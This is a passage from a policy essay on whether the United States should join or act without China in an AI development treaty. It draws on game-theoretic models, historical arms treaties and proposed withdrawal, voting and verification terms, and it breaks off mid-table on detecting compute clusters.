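The example makes the unlikely assumptions that a joint treaty removes all danger and delays no benefits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a working paper with illustrative numbers, simulates a leader and a follower six months behind. The risk of catastrophe is 80% if both race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for twelve months and 27% if both do. With those risks in the example, joining is worth 0.73 to China and staying out is worth 0.79, so China stays out even though $q$ is far above 10%. China's choice depends on how much safer the joint treaty is than American restraint alone, and in Gan's simulation the difference is only two percentage points.

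His low figures also depend on the assumption that the danger ends for both countries as soon as one of them reaches the top of his capability scale, perhaps because the winner stops the other. If both programmes instead run to completion, the risk is 79% even with a 24-month mutual pause.

The example also assumes that members comply, and China has its own reason to worry that the United States would not. If the United States broke the treaty while China kept it, the American chance of winning might rise to 0.95. Cheating would then be worth more to the United States than the treaty whenever the remaining risk was below about 30%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a similar temptation between two AI companies and suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China. When each side sees its rival's progress only after a delay, a side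 that secretly advances can build a bigger lead before the other responds. In the middle range of risk, both sides keep slowing down only if the delay is short enough.

In the example, an even race favours a treaty, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, finds that races are hardest to stop when the two sides are level. Cheating explains the apparent conflict, because the preprint compares pausing with racing while the rival pauses. Cutting corners is most tempting when a small advantage can decide the race, so two equal rivals may have the most reason both to want a treaty and to break it.

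This calculation also leaves out time. Governments would have to keep deciding whether to cooperate as circumstances changed. In Gan's simulation, both countries continue to accumulate chips during a pause. If the leader stayed frozen, a follower that broke the pause at the start could catch up in 12 months. After one year of the pause it could do so in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. That leaves less time to respond to a breach, and preventing one requires more monitoring. At the costs he assumes, cooperation can last about 19 months, or nearly 32 if the cost of monitoring is halved. A treaty that both countries willingly join may later stop suiting one of them, even if neither has changed its view of the risks.

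Perhaps the largest omission is disagreement about the danger. The United States will decide based on what Americans believe about $p$, and China based on what its leaders believe about $p$ and $q$. If Washington puts the risk at 5% and Beijing puts it at 40%, an equal treaty fails because Washington won't join. Roussel and colleagues add that governments don't decide as a single person would, and that a party facing an election may prefer a policy that harms the country in the long run.

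### The case for restraint without China

Some people think the United States should slow down even if China refuses to. Whether they are right depends largely on two numbers in the example: the 0.3 chance of winning that remains after the United States binds itself, and the danger $q$ that remains when China doesn't. If $w$ is the American chance of winning under restraint and winning is worth 1.5, then restraint alone beats an open race when

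$$(0.2 + 1.3w)(1 - q) > 1.24(1 - p).$$

If an open race carries a 30% risk and American restraint alone would cut it to 10%, the United States should restrain itself as long as it would still have at least a 59% chance of winning. If restraint would cut the risk only to 25%, it would need about a 74% chance. Each of the main arguments for acting alone changes the estimate of the risk under restraint, the chance of winning, or both.

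#### Danger from one's own systems

A company that loses control of its AI endangers its own country first, and the most advanced systems are American. This argument raises $p$, and it also lowers $q$ relative to $p$, because a pause removes the danger from American laboratories. If the risk is high enough, the United States does better to lose the race than to run it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for domestic regulation, gives an example in which the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% with no regulation and around 40% with American rules that still keep the country ahead of China. With those risks, racing is worth 0.31 to the United States and restraint alone is worth 0.74. If the United States lost its lead because of the rules and its chance of winning fell to 0.3, restraint would still be slightly better, at 0.35.

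Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result by a different method. They compare racing with advancing only as fast as safety work does. When the risk is high enough, a leader gains by slowing down briefly, even against a rival that never slows, because the safe period is worth more than the advantage it loses. At lower risk the leader should keep racing, though the benefit over slowing down can be small. In one of their examples, slowing down against such a rival reduces the leader's expected payoff by about 1.5%.

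The reply is that Chinese systems would be dangerous too. If a catastrophe anywhere ruins everyone and China keeps going at full speed, American restraint may leave $q$ close to $p$. In Gan's simulation, the design of a limit can determine whether it helps when only one country adopts it. Two of the AI Futures Project's suggested rules, a monthly ceiling on risk and a ban on using the newest models for AI research, lower the danger from American systems but raise the danger to the world when the follower keeps racing. Both rules slow the leader most when AI is already very capable, which gives the follower time to catch up at the most dangerous stage. Rules that reserve computing power for customers spread the delay more evenly.

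Some officials accept the danger and still prefer speed. Lawfare reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In terms of the example, he is in effect claiming that $p$ is low or that losing is nearly as bad as catastrophe.

#### Followers who learn from the leader

Chinese developers learn from American ones, partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The AI Futures Project counts this as a reason for the United States to slow down by itself, because Chinese companies would then have less to copy or steal, which would slow China too. If this is right, $w$ is higher and $q$ may be lower.

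Gan shows how large the effect could be. In his model, the follower advances through its own research and by closing a fixed share of the gap each month. Once the leader stops, this second source of progress shrinks with the gap. A follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader needs twelve months to catch up instead of six. The leader could also slow down without stopping and stay ahead with less than 1% of its computing power devoted to research, compared with 50% at full speed. But its lead would keep shrinking, leaving it less time to respond if the follower speeds up.

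This calculation takes the twelve months as an input from the AI Futures Project, and the 81% comes from fitting the model to it. If Scher and colleagues' guess of about six months is closer, most of the benefit disappears. *America First*, an essay that describes its own argument for an American slowdown as speculation, suggests measuring how much of each foreign release depends on public American models. A reliable measurement would do a lot to settle the matter, but until someone produces one, a government that paused expecting China to slow down would be taking a large risk.

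#### A rival too far behind to exploit the pause

If China doesn't have the chips to overtake the United States, $w$ stays high whatever Washington does. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at tenfold and the cost of the main safety rules under discussion at perhaps 1% to 2%. On those figures, the rules would barely reduce the lead. The argument is much weaker for a ceiling on training, which could cost far more. The same essay notes that most people who want a pause want China to join it.

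The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But this compares two manufacturers, and Chinese developers also use American chips. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese laboratories, cites the estimate but argues that the United States should not relax. It says those laboratories have stayed close to the frontier through smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. Anthropic thinks the United States mainly needs to avoid squandering its advantage.

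Both sides may be right, because a shortage of chips and a small gap between models can exist together. In Gan's simulation, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. A government that wants to be able to slow down alone therefore has a reason to restrict chip sales. Selling chips freely makes China's participation more important.

Roussel and colleagues' model gives some idea of how much the disadvantage of pausing matters. In one possible outcome, which they call Subversion, the leader pauses out of fear while the laggard races to overtake it. For a leader with an 80% chance of winning, a winner-take-all prize, and moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas imply that pausing alone cuts the chance of winning to about 65%. The pause is worthwhile once losing control would be about 0.27 times as bad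 as winning would be good. With less uncertainty, the same pause cuts the chance to about 47%, and losing control has to be nearly three times as bad as winning is good for the pause to be worthwhile.

#### Doubt that China is racing for the same goal

According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers want to apply AI across manufacturing, health care, research and government, rather than build artificial general intelligence. If this is right, China would not rush to exploit an American pause, so $w$ would be higher than 0.3. The remaining danger would also be lower, because nobody in China would be trying to build the most dangerous systems.

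American policymakers and laboratories mostly don't rely on this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports their fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Critics can also point to Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap toward superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. His plans are not government policy, but the leading American developers are private companies too. Beijing's aims might also change once superintelligence looked achievable, especially if its main competitor had stopped trying.

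Doubt about whether China plans to build superintelligence is also a reason to ask it for a binding commitment before giving up on one. A government with no such plans would lose little by promising not to build it, although it might still refuse to let foreign inspectors check.

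## What happened when arms treaties left out or lost a rival

In the worked example, binding the United States alone cut its chance of winning an AI race from 0.8 to 0.3. Nobody can measure that drop in advance, but governments have previously limited their arms while a rival stayed outside the treaty or withdrew from it. The rival's absence did them almost no harm in some cases and helped to end the treaty in others.

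### The 1963 test ban without China

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the best evidence that a treaty without China need not handicap its members. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater to deal with radioactive fallout. The three powers asked France and China to join, but both refused, according to *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a History.com article. Time's *The Nonsigners*, published that summer, put China first among the absentees. The National Security Archive (2003) describes China as determined to test despite the treaty. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

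American senators knew China was staying out when they approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Any party could withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, and American negotiators had wanted that clause largely because of China. The United States did not use the clause in 1964 or later.

China was too far behind to gain much from American restraint. Its first nuclear test came 19 years after the first American one, and by then the United States had nearly 30,000 warheads. China had no missile that could reach the American mainland until the early 1980s.

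The ban also placed few limits on its members. They could still test underground, and the United States carried out several hundred more tests there. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race. The State Department, also quoted there, concedes that it "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons". The Kennedy administration had also promised the Senate that it would keep the weapons laboratories strong and stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, so a sudden advance by an outsider would not have caught the country unprepared.

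The negotiators of the Limited Test Ban Treaty had wanted a broader ban, but the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* describes how earlier talks stalled because the United States pushed for inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. The three powers eventually banned only the tests they could detect from outside each other's territory. Compliance was therefore easy to check and members had to give up little, but the treaty did little to restrict the development of new weapons. It is weak evidence that a treaty could halt a technology while a capable rival stayed out.

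France and China later kept to the treaty's terms without signing it, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes. China's last atmospheric test was in 1980. By then it could also test underground, so it gave up little by following the ban.

### The missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the strongest case on the other side. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987 and gave up all nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019). The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, so the treaty was a good deal for the United States with the rival it feared most.

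China was never a party to the INF Treaty, and at first this hardly mattered. Shephard Media's *US withdrawal from INF upsets China* describes China in 1988 as militarily backward, with few conventional ballistic missiles. Moscow began to complain in the 1990s, when China started fielding mobile short-range missiles. Andrew Erickson, an American scholar of the Chinese military quoted in The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report*, says China eventually built the world's largest arsenal of ground-launched missiles in the range the treaty banned for its two parties.

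The treaty probably didn't cause this build-up. Erickson traces China's interest in conventional missiles to the Gulf War of 1990–91, when its generals saw what American precision weapons could do. But the treaty did stop the United States from answering with the same kind of weapon. Admiral Harry Harris, then the American commander in the Pacific, told senators that he had no missiles in the banned range, while about 90% of China's land-based missiles fell within it (Fox News' *Adm. Harris*).

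Exact numbers are harder to find. According to Army Recognition's *U.S. Intel*, the Pentagon credited China in December 2024 with 3,100 ballistic missiles, 400 of them intercontinental. The remaining 2,700 or so include some that fly less than 500 kilometres, which the treaty would have allowed, but exclude ground-launched cruise missiles, which it would have banned. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) lists several systems clearly within the banned range, such as the DF-21 at 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres and the DF-26 at 3,000 to 4,000. The same report estimates that China has added 50 intermediate-range launchers, though Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, warns that some may still be under construction.

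#### Russia's breach and China's absence

The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019, officially because of Russian violations. *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty* (2019) called the withdrawal "a direct result" of Russia's repeated violations and did not mention China.

The order of events supports him. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019), American officials concluded in 2014 that Russia had developed a banned cruise missile. Congress later ordered the Pentagon to begin work on an American one. In December 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to return to full compliance. If Pompeo meant this, the United States was prepared to stay in the treaty even though China had not joined.

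There are reasons to doubt that he meant it. Trump had already announced in October that he would "terminate" the treaty, citing both Russia's conduct and China's missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The association says neither government then made a serious effort to save it. When Russia offered to put the disputed missile on display, American officials replied that seeing it would not show how far it could fly. The day after the withdrawal, Esper said he wanted to place new intermediate-range missiles in Asia quickly to counter China, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by NDTV, *Inf Missile Treaty*.

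Russian cheating was probably enough to end the INF Treaty by itself, since few governments will keep a two-party limit that the other party is breaking. China's missiles, which the treaty didn't cover, had not ended it in three decades, but they gave the United States a use for the weapons it had agreed to give up, and so less reason to try to save the treaty.

People also disagree about how much the constraint hurt. The treaty still allowed missiles of the same ranges on ships, submarines and aircraft. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service argued that these were enough, and that the United States had few places within range of China to put land-based missiles anyway. Others replied that mobile launchers on land are cheaper and harder to destroy. Japanese officials called the American withdrawal "undesirable" because it might speed up an arms race, even though Japan is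 well within range of Chinese missiles.

After withdrawing from the treaty, the United States was slow to develop the missiles it had given up. Esper said that American programmes were still in their early stages because the country had kept the treaty scrupulously. The Pentagon expected to field a cruise missile about 18 months after its first test, but expected a new ballistic missile to take at least five years. The army received its first ground launcher for Tomahawk cruise missiles at the end of 2022, more than three years after the withdrawal, and sent one to the Philippines in April 2024.

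### Japan and the naval treaties

Japan joined and then left the naval arms treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the most powerful warships of the time). According to the text published by San Diego State University, it allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan could therefore have three tons for every five the United States had.

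Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought an unequal treaty might still suit his country, because the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened it (National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*). According to Wikipedia's *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan had a capital-ship fleet 55% the size of America's and a GDP 18% as large when the talks began. If those figures are roughly right, the treaty gave Japan a slightly better ratio of ships than it already had and protected it from a country that could easily outbuild it.

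The powers kept competing in ships the treaty did not limit. France and Japan used such ships to make up for their inferiority in capital ships, according to the publisher's summary of Pen & Sword's naval history *Warships After London*. The London treaty of 1930 closed much of this gap by limiting American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It allowed Japan about 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers and equal tonnage in submarines. It also largely stopped the building of new battleships through 1936, and required the United States to dispose of three capital ships, Britain five and Japan one (NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

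France and Italy did not accept the 1930 London Naval Treaty's limits on smaller ships. Article 21 therefore let a country bound by those limits exceed them if it judged that new ships built by a country not bound by them materially affected its security (text from the National Library of New Zealand's copy). It had to tell the other bound countries how much it would add and why, and they could then make proportionate increases.

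#### Japan's notice and the response

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. Its ambassador, Saito, rejected the ratio system and said that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). Hull expressed regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty (*Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*). Under the formal notice, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), the treaty would end after 31 December 1936. It ended for every party because one power's notice was enough to terminate it.

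The United States, Britain and France then signed a new treaty in London in March 1936 without Japan. It limited the size and guns of individual ships but not overall tonnage, and it allowed for a Japanese refusal (NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). Battleships could carry guns of up to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted the lower figure by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and the United States fitted its next battleships with 16-inch guns. A similar clause let a party build larger cruisers if any power's construction threatened its security.

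The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons, and adjusting that limit went less smoothly. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, the text contained no automatic increase, so the parties had to negotiate one. They raised the limit to 45,000 tons in June 1938, after Japan had refused to say what it was building. Japan was building the *Yamato*, at more than 60,000 tons.

#### Whether leaving paid off

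According to the R Street Institute, Japan began building warships without restriction after it withdrew from the treaty in 1934, while its former partners had organised their navies around limits Japan no longer recognised. The institute concludes that the treaty favoured the party willing to defect.

The dates don't fit this account well. Japan remained bound until the end of 1936, and the total tonnage limits on its rivals ended when its own did. The United States laid down its first new battleship in October 1937, a few days before Japan laid down the *Yamato*. The treaties were also not the only thing holding the Americans back. In several classes of ship, they had still not built up to their limits by 1934, when Congress authorised them to do so. Katō's reasoning in 1922 also counts against the account, since he valued the treaty because it restrained the richer country.

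R Street has a better case on ship design. Japanese designers started work on the *Yamato* in 1934, while the Americans and British were still planning 35,000-ton ships. Britain ordered 14-inch guns before the April 1937 deadline because waiting would have delayed its ships, so the clause that raised the gun limit took effect too late to help it. The American battleships begun in 1937 and 1938 joined the fleet only in 1941, and most of their successors were not ready when Japan attacked that December.

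Japan's advantage did not last. By the end of 1944 the United States had completed ten new battleships and Japan had completed two. This suggests that a defector can gain a dangerous lead over a stronger industrial power for a few years, but has to win before that power catches up.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed even though the main rivals had joined it. It banned the development and possession of biological weapons, and it could not enter into force until the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had ratified it. All three had done so by March 1975.

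According to the R Street Institute, the Soviet Union began a secret biological weapons programme immediately after signing the Biological Weapons Convention and built one of the largest in history. The convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials publicly voiced suspicions after an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 but could not prove them, so R Street slightly overstates the case when it says that the compliant parties never saw the breach coming. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

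R Street also says South Africa and Iraq were later found to have had secret programmes. Iraq had signed the convention but did not ratify it until 1991, so it was not a party during the main years of its programme. A list of treaty cheats can easily include states like Iraq that had accepted hardly any obligations under the treaty at the time.

The harm the breach did to the United States is harder to judge. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, more than two years before the convention opened for signature, because he judged that the country did not need such weapons, partly because it had nuclear ones. The convention therefore required the United States to give up very little that it still wanted. Soviet cheating did not overturn the military balance, although it exposed people everywhere to the risk of an accident or an attack. Secretly training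 a powerful AI model could do more harm to a rival that complied with a treaty if the model gave its owner a general advantage that nuclear weapons could not offset.

### What makes a missing rival dangerous

These cases suggest that a rival's absence does the most harm when the rival is close behind, when the members give up something of great military value, and when they would need a long time to recover it. A drafter can check a proposed treaty against these conditions, but whether they hold is partly a matter of judgement, and four or five treaties are too few to establish a general rule.

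#### How close the rival is

A rival's lag has to be compared with the length of the treaty. China was almost two decades behind when the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed in 1963, and its missiles became a serious American grievance only many years after the INF Treaty of 1987. Finke uses a working figure of seven months for the American lead in AI. Mahmood's newspaper column *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (2026) reports estimates of six to twelve months. A two-year halt in American development would outlast any of these leads unless China slowed down as well.

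Mahmood notes that most of China's computing power comes from smuggled or remotely accessed American chips. China looks further behind if one counts only the chips it makes itself, so how far behind it is depends partly on whether the United States can enforce its export controls.

Mahmood also argues that arms control has succeeded only between equals, except when the weaker side accepted a bad deal because it expected to lose the competition. He says no leader has ever given up an overall strategic advantage through arms control. The Washington treaty is at least difficult to reconcile with that claim, because the United States gave up its chance to outbuild everyone. But the treaty also supports part of his argument, because Japan's resentment of the ratio helped to destroy it. A higher compute limit for the United States might persuade it to sign an AI treaty, but might also lead China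 to leave a few years later.

#### What the members give up

The test ban changed where its members could test but let them keep improving their weapons. An AI treaty could similarly allow large training runs only in data centres with strong protection against theft and loss of control. American developers would face some expense and delay, but they could keep advancing even if China refused to join.

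A low ceiling on training compute would require them to give up much more. Competition would probably shift to better data and algorithms, as naval competition shifted to unrestricted types of ships in the 1920s, but nobody knows how far these could make up for the missing compute.

#### How fast they could recover

Members of an AI treaty might recover faster than the United States did after the INF Treaty. Finke considers an outsider that acquires enough chips to match the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre build so far took around four months, and the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale would take 12 months. He recommends a four-month notice period so that members could respond in time. That is relatively short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study he cites.

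How quickly members could resume large training runs after leaving would depend heavily on what the treaty does with existing hardware. Members that kept their chips running on permitted work could restart soon, while those that dismantled their data centres would be closer to the position of the American army in 2019, which had to start almost from nothing. Skilled teams would matter too, which is why the Kennedy administration's promise to preserve its weapons laboratories was important.

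Finke suggests that members might also have a legal exit if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking them. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention sometimes allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances. But it applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and governments that signed without China could hardly claim that Chinese progress had surprised them. It is safer to state in advance, as the naval drafters did, what members may do in response to an outsider's actions.

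#### Where the comparison fails

The 1963 test ban and the 1987 INF Treaty bound the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States, and left out China, which was then a weaker third country. In AI, China is the main rival. Restraint by Britain, France or Japan would do little to compensate the United States for being bound while China was free. The closest historical match is the London naval treaty of 1936, which left out Japan, the strongest naval rival in the Pacific. Its members signed only after loosening the limits and adding clauses that let them respond to Japan.

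Nuclear weapons also keep much of their value when a rival acquires them. The American arsenal could still deter an attack after China's first test, and it didn't matter much who had the newer bombs. A small lead in AI may matter more, because it could grow quickly if advanced systems can speed up the research that produces their successors, which missiles can't do. But if a country with the second-best AI can still defend itself, the test ban is a better guide to an AI treaty than this difference suggests.

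A rival can also steal a copy of an AI model, which it could never do with a fleet. China could use stolen model weights to close part of the gap during an American pause without training anything itself. A notice period based on how long data centres take to build would not protect against this.

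## Drafting terms that protect sovereignty: exit, decision-making and inspection

A government that limits its own AI companies by treaty will want to know how it can leave, who can change the rules later and how much foreign inspectors will see. Careful drafting can ease each of these worries, but most of the concessions also weaken the treaty's limits on the other members.

### Leaving the treaty

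A treaty without a withdrawal clause is hard to leave. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member may withdraw from such a treaty without every other party's consent only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A government that wants to be free to leave should therefore insist on a written exit clause.

Finke surveyed the exit terms of major arms control and environmental treaties. None specified a condition that would end the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The clauses mostly deal with a member that wants to leave early, and their terms vary a good deal.

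| Treaty | Accepted reason for leaving | Notice | Members that have used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Any | Two years | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Extraordinary events | Three months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Extraordinary events | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Extraordinary events | Three months | None |
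| Paris Agreement (2015) | Any, after three years in force | One year | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Extraordinary events | One year | None |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its text requires three.)

Most of the arms control treaties in the table use the same "extraordinary events" withdrawal formula as the 1963 test ban. The member itself decides whether such events have occurred, which protects its sovereignty well but does less to prevent disputes. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President Bush cited the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states, and the treaty simply ended. North Korea cited hostile American policy when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't accept that it has left. Finke rates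 the formula high for sovereignty but low for verifiability, because nobody can establish objectively whether the events were extraordinary enough.

He still recommends it for an AI treaty, with four months' notice. He bases that period on how fast an outsider with enough chips could build a data centre. A member that noticed the construction on the first day and gave notice at once would be free to exceed the limit just as the outsider became able to reach it. If the member noticed a month late, the outsider would have a month's head start.

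The calculation assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent an outsider's purchase of chips, and that data centres don't become quicker to build. It also assumes that China and all the NATO countries are members, and that the outsider is some other country that starts well behind. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether. Four months is the wrong number for a treaty without China, because China already has chips and data centres and wouldn't have to build anything before it began to catch up.

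#### What an easy exit costs

An easy exit makes joining less risky, because a government that has misjudged the dangers and benefits of AI can leave with four months' notice. But it also means that members can never count on more than four further months of restraint from each other. A member could also spend years in the treaty buying chips and building data centres for permitted work, then give notice when it was ready to race.

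A fixed expiry date has a similar drawback, because developers who expect no renewal can prepare for the day the limits lapse. Finke accepts some of this risk by proposing a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A member that wanted the treaty to end would only have to wait and refuse to agree.

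Scher and colleagues' draft makes leaving much harder. It has no expiry date and requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. Before leaving, a country must also hand over its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable, while other members watch. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond anything they readily found in past treaties. The United States would keep a formal right to leave, but using it would mean giving up most of its AI industry, which is unlikely to satisfy a senator who wants a way out. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. These would make the commitment very hard to break, but they would probably be the least acceptable terms to anyone worried about foreign control.

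A drafter could compromise by setting two notice periods for withdrawal, for instance four months for a member that can show an outsider is approaching the training limit and twelve months for any other reason. The treaty would have to define in advance what evidence qualifies, or any departing member could claim the shorter period.

### Who can change the rules

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Their draft is one of the most detailed available, and it does much more than cap new training runs at $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP need advance approval, while smaller ones need none. Developers may add no more than $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training to a model that existed before the agreement. Any set of chips more powerful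 than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. An American free-speech objection would probably be strongest here. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. They note that courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional.

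Removing the research restriction would answer the objection, but it would weaken the training limit over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer three years from now could match a model trained today with $10^{24}$ FLOP by using about $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the largest set the draft leaves unmonitored, could do that in about 27 days. The estimate comes from past trends and may not hold for such small clusters. But if it is roughly right, a treaty that does not restrict research would need ever lower limits and inspections of owners with ever fewer chips.

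#### A veto for each power

An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Each member could also veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement day to day. In an emergency, the head of that agency could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. No new limit could therefore bind the United States for more than thirty days against its will.

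Other countries get much less protection. An amendment takes effect for every member as soon as the Council agrees on it, so Washington and Beijing could change the obligations of France or India without their consent. The Council may invite other members to join its debates and may later admit some of them, but it doesn't have to.

The veto protects the two countries that hold it from new rules, but it also lets each block changes to existing rules that the other wants. If American scientists concluded that larger models were safe, China could refuse to raise the ceiling. If better algorithms made the ceiling too high, either country could refuse to lower it. The draft also requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before any run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop an American company from training a model of moderate size,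 and many Americans would object to that more than to anything the Council might do.

The rule for inspecting suspicious sites is the weakest part of the design. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site where a member suspects cheating, needs the Council's consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. On a council of two, that rule would let either country inspect the other. This would protect sovereignty less but give each side far more reason to trust the treaty.

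#### Majority votes and independent regulators

With only two members, a majority vote is the same as consensus, so the choice between them matters only once the Council grows. If each member independently has a 90% chance of supporting a sensible change, two members will both agree 81% of the time, but five will all agree only 59% of the time. A simple majority of the five would approve the change 99% of the time. Real governments don't vote independently, so these figures show only the direction of the effect. A majority could keep the limits up to date, but it could also outvote the United States or China on a matter of national security, and neither is likely to join on those terms. A drafter might reserve the veto for the limits and let a majority settle technical definitions, although in AI the definition of a training run can matter as much as the limit placed on it.

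Finke also considers letting a scientific council rule on when AI development has become safe enough to resume. He expects governments to see this as a loss of sovereignty, since they may be more or less cautious than the experts, or may worry more about unemployment than about extinction. He would therefore let an expert organisation propose the conditions and leave the decision to the member states.

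Some treaty proposals rely on domestic regulators who are independent enough from politicians to halt training runs and withdraw licences. This fits poorly with China's system, because Chinese regulators work within a state that the Communist Party directs and can't easily enforce a rule against a company that senior officials want to succeed. Local leaders, who gain from growth and prestige, may also shield a successful AI company from both Beijing and foreigners. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, some provincial authorities under-reported emissions until the central government sent its own inspection teams.

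If a treaty required independent regulators, China would have to either change how it is governed or falsely claim that it had. China's civil nuclear industry offers a more realistic model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, carries out inspections there alongside Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. Those agencies aren't independent, but outsiders can check their technical work. A treaty could specify what each country must be able to demonstrate and let it choose its own institutions. That would also prevent foreigners from redesigning United States agencies.

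Scher and colleagues mostly take this approach. Their draft requires every member to have an agency that enforces the research rules, but doesn't require the agency to be independent. The United States and China each run their own verification effort using their intelligence services, and the technical body must give both of them everything it learns, so neither has to trust the other's regulator or the international staff. But two rival intelligence services would then receive a regularly updated register of where every large AI cluster in the member countries is, which would serve as a list of targets in a war.

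### Checking without seeing everything

Inspectors can count a company's chips without reading its code. The least intrusive methods reveal little more than where the hardware is, and finding out what it is doing requires more intrusive ones.

#### Satellites and other national intelligence

The United States and China already spy on each other's data centres, so a treaty that relies on intelligence requires them to give up almost nothing. Scher and colleagues borrow a clause from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under which members promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other sensors or deliberately hide things from them.

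Large data centres are easy to spot. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use seven megawatts before cooling, and the site gives off heat that satellites can detect. A government might disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter, which needs a comparable power supply, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit all the smelters. Smaller clusters are harder to find. The table shows how long each would take to reach the draft's training ceiling and how easily others could locate it, as judged by Scher and colleagues in 2025.

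| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easy |
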